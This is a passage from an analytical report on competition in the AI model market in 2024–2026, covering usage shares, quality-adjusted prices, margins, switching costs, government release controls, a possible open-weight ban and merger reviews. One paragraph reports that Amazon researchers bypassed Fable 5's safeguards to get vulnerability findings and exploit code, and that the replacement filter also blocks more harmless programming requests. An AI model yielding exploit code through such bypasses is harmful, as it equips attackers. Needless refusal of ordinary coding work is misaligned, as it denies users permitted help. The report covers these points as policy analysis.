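Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* notes that OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately independent developers. OpenRouter's figures leave out people using ChatGPT, companies buying directly from Anthropic or through Amazon's cloud, and anyone running a downloaded model.

Evidence from businesses suggests a slower shift. Ramp, which handles payments for companies, tracks its customers' spending on AI. Fortune (2026) reports that in July, 6.1% of Ramp's customers that buy AI paid for a platform serving open and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. This share doesn't measure how much each company spent, and it could miss companies that get the same models through their ordinary cloud provider.

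Surveys can be harder to interpret, partly because their publishers often have an interest in the result. A survey by Mozilla and SlashData found that 79% of developers use open models and 71% use closed ones, with 50% using both. These figures suit Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, though that doesn't make them false. They also don't measure how much each developer uses a model, so someone who tried an open model once a month would count as much as someone who ran a business on it.

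Downloads are a measure of interest in open-weight models. BestHub's *Chinese LLMs Surge Ahead* attributes to Stanford HAI an estimate that Chinese models had 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American ones. Downloads show what developers are experimenting with better than they show market share, because one download may serve a million people, while automated software may download the same file hundreds of times without anyone using it.

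Usage in China is concentrated. 张 cites an estimate that ByteDance handled 49.5% of the tokens that customers processed on Chinese public clouds in 2025. That share alone adds about 2,450 points to the HHI. Despite this share, ByteDance earned only about $221 million from the business that year.

### How the OECD adjusts prices for quality

The OECD's price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by roughly half each year. It fell for every kind of use, including coding and work by agents.

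A simple average of list prices would miss most of this, because developers often release a better model at the old price. Suppose the best model of 2024 scored 40 on a quality index and cost $10 per million tokens. By 2026 the best model scores 80 and still costs $10, but a newer model that scores 40 costs $2. A quality-adjusted index tracks changes in the price of a given quality, which in this example has fallen by 80%.

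Mozilla estimates that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or threefold a year. The OECD's estimate is lower because Mozilla follows only the cheapest seller. Both estimates depend on benchmarks, so if models' scores have improved faster than their usefulness, as private tests of some models suggest, the true fall in prices is smaller.

Lower token prices don't necessarily mean lower bills. An agent may read hundreds of files, write a program, test it and start again. The OECD notes that it can use orders of magnitude more tokens than a chatbot. If a simple answer takes 1,000 tokens at $10 per million, it costs one cent. An agent's task that takes 500,000 tokens at $2 per million costs a dollar. The agent does far more work, but its task costs a hundred times as much even though each token costs 80% less.

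Total spending has risen enormously as a result. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue grew from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to about $55 billion by the end of March 2026, or 26-fold. If their prices fell by 80%, customers were buying about 130 times as much AI, adjusted for quality:

26 ÷ 0.2 = 130

This is only a rough calculation, because much of the revenue comes from subscriptions, which the OECD's index doesn't cover.

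### What falling prices show about competition

Falling prices and frequent changes of leader are consistent with effective competition, as CCIA says. But prices would also have fallen without much competition, because better chips and software have made models cheaper to run.

Even a monopolist can pass on a fall in costs. Let e be the percentage of sales a company loses when it raises its price by 1%. If e stays the same at every price and is greater than 1, the most profitable price is

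price = cost × e/(e − 1)

With e = 2, a monopolist charges twice its cost. If the cost of a task falls from $1.00 to $0.20, its price falls from $2.00 to $0.40. In a perfectly competitive market, the price would fall from $1.00 to $0.20. The price falls by 80% in both cases, so the OECD's index doesn't show whether the market is a monopoly or perfectly competitive.

Margins are more informative. Rhodium Group estimates gross margins of about 65% for Anthropic, 45% for DeepSeek, 26% for Z.ai and 18% for MiniMax. By the same formula, in which the margin equals 1/e, a 1% price rise would lose Anthropic about 1.5% of its sales and Z.ai about 3.8%. Anthropic's customers therefore seem to care less about price than Z.ai's. This is some evidence of market power, though the companies also have to pay for research and training out of these margins. The formula assumes that companies are maximising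 current profit, but some may be charging less to win customers.

Anthropic's filing provides direct evidence of price competition. Lower prices on new models and contract discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. OpenAI had made "aggressive price cuts", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Competition therefore seems to have cost Anthropic only about 3.5% of its third-quarter revenue.

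DeepSeek raised its output prices 2.3- to 4.6-fold in August, according to Mozilla. Huxiu reports that Z.ai's API prices rose 101% in the first half of 2026 while API usage grew 40-fold. Customers evidently valued its newer models enough to pay more. A shortage of chips could also have pushed prices up, so these increases don't prove that competition has weakened.

### How easily can a company switch?

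Changing models can take a programmer a few minutes. On OpenRouter, a developer can swap models without rewriting the application, for a fee of about 5%, according to Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth*. DeepSeek's API also works with software written for OpenAI's. Many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract to keep them from switching.

A company that relies on a model for important work still has to test the replacement. The new model may use a tool incorrectly or fail to follow instructions written for the old one, and the company's lawyers and security staff may need to approve the supplier. If a business spends $1 million a year on a model and switches to an equally good one that costs 30% less, it saves $25,000 a month. If moving costs $100,000 in staff time, the savings take four months to cover it. Rapid progress gives companies more reasons to switch, but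 it also gives them a reason to wait, because models stay on the economic frontier for only about three months on average and an even better offer would probably arrive before the savings had covered the move.

It is harder for a company to move to an open-weight model that it runs itself. In Mozilla's survey, 27% of respondents named the cost of computing as an obstacle to using open models, 26% named security, privacy or compliance, and 24% named maintenance. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Renting an open-weight model from a cloud provider can spare a company much of this work, and can also make a Chinese model easier to accept. Airbnb told CNBC that it makes limited use of Chinese open-weight models, and only through certified American providers.

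Developers are trying to make it harder for customers to leave. Huxiu describes Chinese companies building their models into office software and other products that people use every day, because the models are easy to replace. The OECD expects security to become another barrier to switching. An agent with access to a company's email, code and payment systems needs careful controls. A large supplier can sell the agent and the controls together, so replacing the agent would mean replacing the controls too.

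## Government decisions that open or close the market

Customers can also lose a model because a government intervenes. In June 2026 a US export order took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then the highest-scoring model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, off the market three days after its release. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. American officials now influence which frontier models go on sale, when, and who gets them first. Competition authorities have had much less effect and have so far left the partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs almost unchanged.

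### The order on early government access

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the government tests models' hacking ability with a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models can join a voluntary framework, in which they give the government access for up to 30 days and work with it to choose "trusted partners" that get the models early.

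The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. If a developer waited six weeks while its rivals released freely, it could lose nearly half of the roughly three months a model typically spends on the OECD's economic frontier. The loss would probably be smaller, because labs spend weeks testing a new model anyway and the government can run its tests at the same time.

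The order also rules out using these provisions to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different legal power to stop Anthropic from selling two models.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic gave Fable 5 strong safeguards for general use and offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for cyberdefence.

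| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI offers GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone |

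Kahn (2026) reported that the ban applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so the order cut off Americans too.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same exploit. Anthropic has a stake in this result, but if it is right, the order removed a leading product without taking any ability away from attackers, who could have used another model.

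The withdrawal lasted 19 days and did no obvious lasting harm to Anthropic, whose revenue grew by 47% in the following quarter. To get the model back on sale, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for research. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

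### Is this a licensing system?

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, according to Quartz (2026). Chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The first group to get access included around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Conner argues that the government decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. No single step amounts to licensing, but after the action against Anthropic a company can't comfortably refuse a "voluntary"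 request. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the other side of American politics, had reached much the same conclusion in June.

The White House disagrees. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that release decisions belong entirely to the companies.

Conner is right about the government's leverage. A company can legally release a model without asking permission, but it now knows that the Commerce Department may stop it from selling to foreigners. A company that can't check its customers' nationality would then have to stop selling the model altogether. The evidence for a permanent licensing system is weaker and rests mainly on two cases in one month. American labs have released many strong models since then, including Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2, but a licensing system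 that approved most applications would look the same from outside.

In one respect the arrangement is harder on companies than ordinary licensing, where an applicant can read the criteria and usually challenge a refusal in court. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but kept it secret. The campaign group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release any details.

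### Does licensing favour large companies?

Compliance is largely a fixed cost, so it takes a larger share of a small developer's revenue. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before Fable 5's launch. If meeting the government's expectations cost $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue of $65 billion, but 12.5% of the revenue of a company earning $400 million a year, as Mistral was in January.

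Most small developers don't face this burden yet, because the framework covers only models with advanced hacking ability. Reflection's Beam and Thinking Machines' Inkling models are probably too weak to qualify. A start-up would face the burden as it approached the frontier, which is also when it would begin to threaten the leaders. Newcomers can't look up the threshold, because the benchmark is classified.

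Government favouritism could matter more than paperwork. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" in which the government intervenes in individual companies without clear rules. Conner warns that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. Even large companies have limited protection against this. Anthropic was one of the two largest developers by revenue when the government stopped its sales, and it was already fighting the Defense Department in court.

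Anthropic wants strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Such rules would suit a company that already has the staff to comply, but they would make favouritism harder. But the United States has little power to regulate foreign labs. The risk consultancy RANE (2026) argues that the limits on releases could help Chinese developers win sales abroad.

### Why foreign buyers want their own suppliers

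Some foreign customers had already had to wait for the best American models. In April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. This is a reasonable way to release a dangerous model, but it gives those organisations a head start. In June the government let a set of American organisations resume using Mythos 5 while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners. A European bank outside the first group had to defend itself against the same hackers with weaker tools.

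Several European bodies named the June withdrawal as a reason to reduce their dependence on the United States:

- Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, called it a "further illustration of why Europe needs to strengthen its technological sovereignty", according to The Decoder. He also told Euronews (2026) that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners.
- French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described it as a step towards making it normal for countries to cut off foreign access to digital services.
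- Daniel Abbou, president of the industry group European AI Forum, said that those who do not control AI "will be controlled by it", and called on Europe to put its own suppliers first.

AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports that politicians joined in, including Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands. This is good evidence that the withdrawal strengthened the political case for European suppliers, but weaker evidence that customers changed what they bought. European advocates had already wanted more domestic AI for years, and the EU was planning its gigafactories well before June.

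German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that the shutdown strengthened the case for European companies such as Mistral. Mistral has used the same argument to sell Large 4, but Large 4 is much weaker than the models that customers fear losing. Suppose a company earns $10 million a year more with the best closed model than with the best model it could run itself. If it loses the closed model for 19 days a year and can switch to the other immediately, it loses about

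$10 million × 19/365 ≈ $520,000

The company would lose far more by giving up the closed model altogether. Its best choice is to keep using that model and have a weaker one ready. Short withdrawals should therefore create more demand for backups than for replacements. This conclusion would not hold for a hospital that can't tolerate an interruption, or for a government that expects a long cut-off during a conflict.

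A backup model doesn't have to be European. Another American lab's would have been enough in June, because the order covered only Anthropic. A company worried about a wider American ban would be safer with open weights it has already downloaded, including Chinese ones.

### The debate over banning open-weight models

Washington considered restricting those too. By early September it had "debated a ban and declined it", in Mozilla's words.

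The security argument for a ban is that the developer of an open-weight model cannot switch it off, and users can train its safeguards away. Anthropic, by contrast, could switch Fable 5 off within hours because the model ran on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled.

A ban would have been difficult to write and enforce. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only if they are applied at the right points. For instance, a government could act before a model is published or restrict the cloud companies that host it.

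The effect on the number of suppliers would have depended on whose models the ban covered. A ban on publishing American weights would have affected Amazon, Thinking Machines and Reflection. Amazon could have sold access to its model instead, but Reflection would have lost its main appeal, which is that it offers American customers an open alternative to Chinese models. Customers who wanted open weights would then have depended even more on Chinese models.

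A ban on Chinese open-weight models would have had a larger immediate effect on usage. They made up seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August. American open-weight developers would have gained customers but lost access to Chinese designs and data, which Thinking Machines built on for its first model.

A ban on all open-weight models would have restricted the market most. Of the 85 organisations with a model on OpenRouter at the end of 2025, only ten offered closed ones, so up to 75 would have had to close their models or leave. The actual loss would have been smaller, because some of the 75 only modified other developers' models.

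The quality of the models a ban would have removed matters more than their number. On 1 September the top four models on the Intelligence Index were closed and the next four were open, according to Mozilla. A ban would have kept the top four and removed their closest followers, which also tend to be much cheaper. Goldstein and Salib's argument that AI isn't a natural monopoly depends on followers like these. Revenue would have changed much less, because open-weight developers collect little of it.

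### Would a freeze entrench the leaders?

Some people want to slow or freeze the development of more capable AI because they think it is too dangerous. Critics reply that a freeze would protect the leading companies. Chilson (2025) made a broader argument about regulation, telling Congress that the best way to expand competition in AI is to remove old regulatory barriers and resist adding new ones. Supporters of a freeze answer that rules can apply only to the largest developers.

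As critics argue, a freeze on all training would make existing differences in model quality permanent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would keep selling the best models, while a new lab such as Safe Superintelligence could never finish its first model.

A ceiling at the leaders' present level would have nearly the opposite effect. Followers could keep training until they reached it. The best Chinese developers, which are five to eight months behind on most broad measures, might get there within about a year. If training costs keep falling at the rate Epoch AI estimates, after two years a newcomer could reach the ceiling for about an eighth of today's cost. The leaders would still have their customers and computing power, but they would lose their advantage in quality.

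This should also worry supporters of a freeze, because if today's best models are already dangerous, a ceiling would let many more companies build equally dangerous ones. A ceiling that applied only in the United States would let Chinese labs catch up and then move ahead.

Rules that apply only to large developers are practical, at least for now. California's AI safety law already works this way, with thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in annual revenue for its strictest category. Thinking Machines' first model used about a ninth of that compute, and Mistral's Large 4 used no more than about a fifth. According to the law firm Pillsbury, New York has also passed laws on frontier models, and a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws. The California law requires safety measures, not a freeze, but a freeze could use the same kind of threshold as long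 as lawmakers kept raising the compute figure.

### Competition enforcement

Governments can also open a market by blocking mergers or ending unfair contracts. CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* warns that large technology companies have both the means and the motive to use their market power against smaller AI developers. Authorities in Britain and the EU have looked at several of their deals with labs:

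| Authority | Deal | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | Not a merger it could review |
| CMA | Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | A merger; cleared |
| CMA | Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Too little business in Britain to review |
| CMA | Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not gained enough influence |
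| CMA | Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had influence but not control |
| European Commission | Microsoft and OpenAI | June 2024 | Microsoft had not gained lasting control |
| European Commission | Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Dropped after member states withdrew their requests for a review |

None of these reviews blocked a deal or changed its terms. Most ended before the authority assessed whether the deal harmed competition. Merger law mainly applies when one company gains control or significant influence over another. A cloud company can make a lab depend on it through a small shareholding and a very large computing contract without meeting that test.

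The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff reported in January 2025 that the partnerships could make it harder for the labs to change cloud suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about the labs. Such studies aren't binding on companies. In October 2024 the FTC was also examining Amazon's hiring deal with the start-up Adept, and what remained of Adept was giving up model development, according to Fortune (2024).

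American courts have done more about distribution. In September 2025 a federal judge barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals for its Gemini app, as one of the remedies in the government's case against Google's search monopoly. Google can still pay phone makers to carry Gemini, but it can't require them to exclude its rivals.

European regulators have shifted their attention from the partnerships to the cloud companies. In July 2025 a CMA inquiry recommended investigating whether Amazon and Microsoft need special rules for their cloud businesses. That November the European Commission began assessing whether to designate both companies' cloud services as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, and aimed to finish within a year. Rules that made it cheaper to move data and software between clouds would help labs change suppliers, but wouldn't increase the number of chips available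 to rent.

In 2024 Britain did not review Amazon's investment in Anthropic because Anthropic's British turnover was below the £70 million threshold. That reason probably no longer applies, so a similar deal today would be much more likely to face a full review. The threshold has since risen to £100 million, but if even 1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue of $65 billion now comes from Britain, that is $650 million, far above the new threshold.
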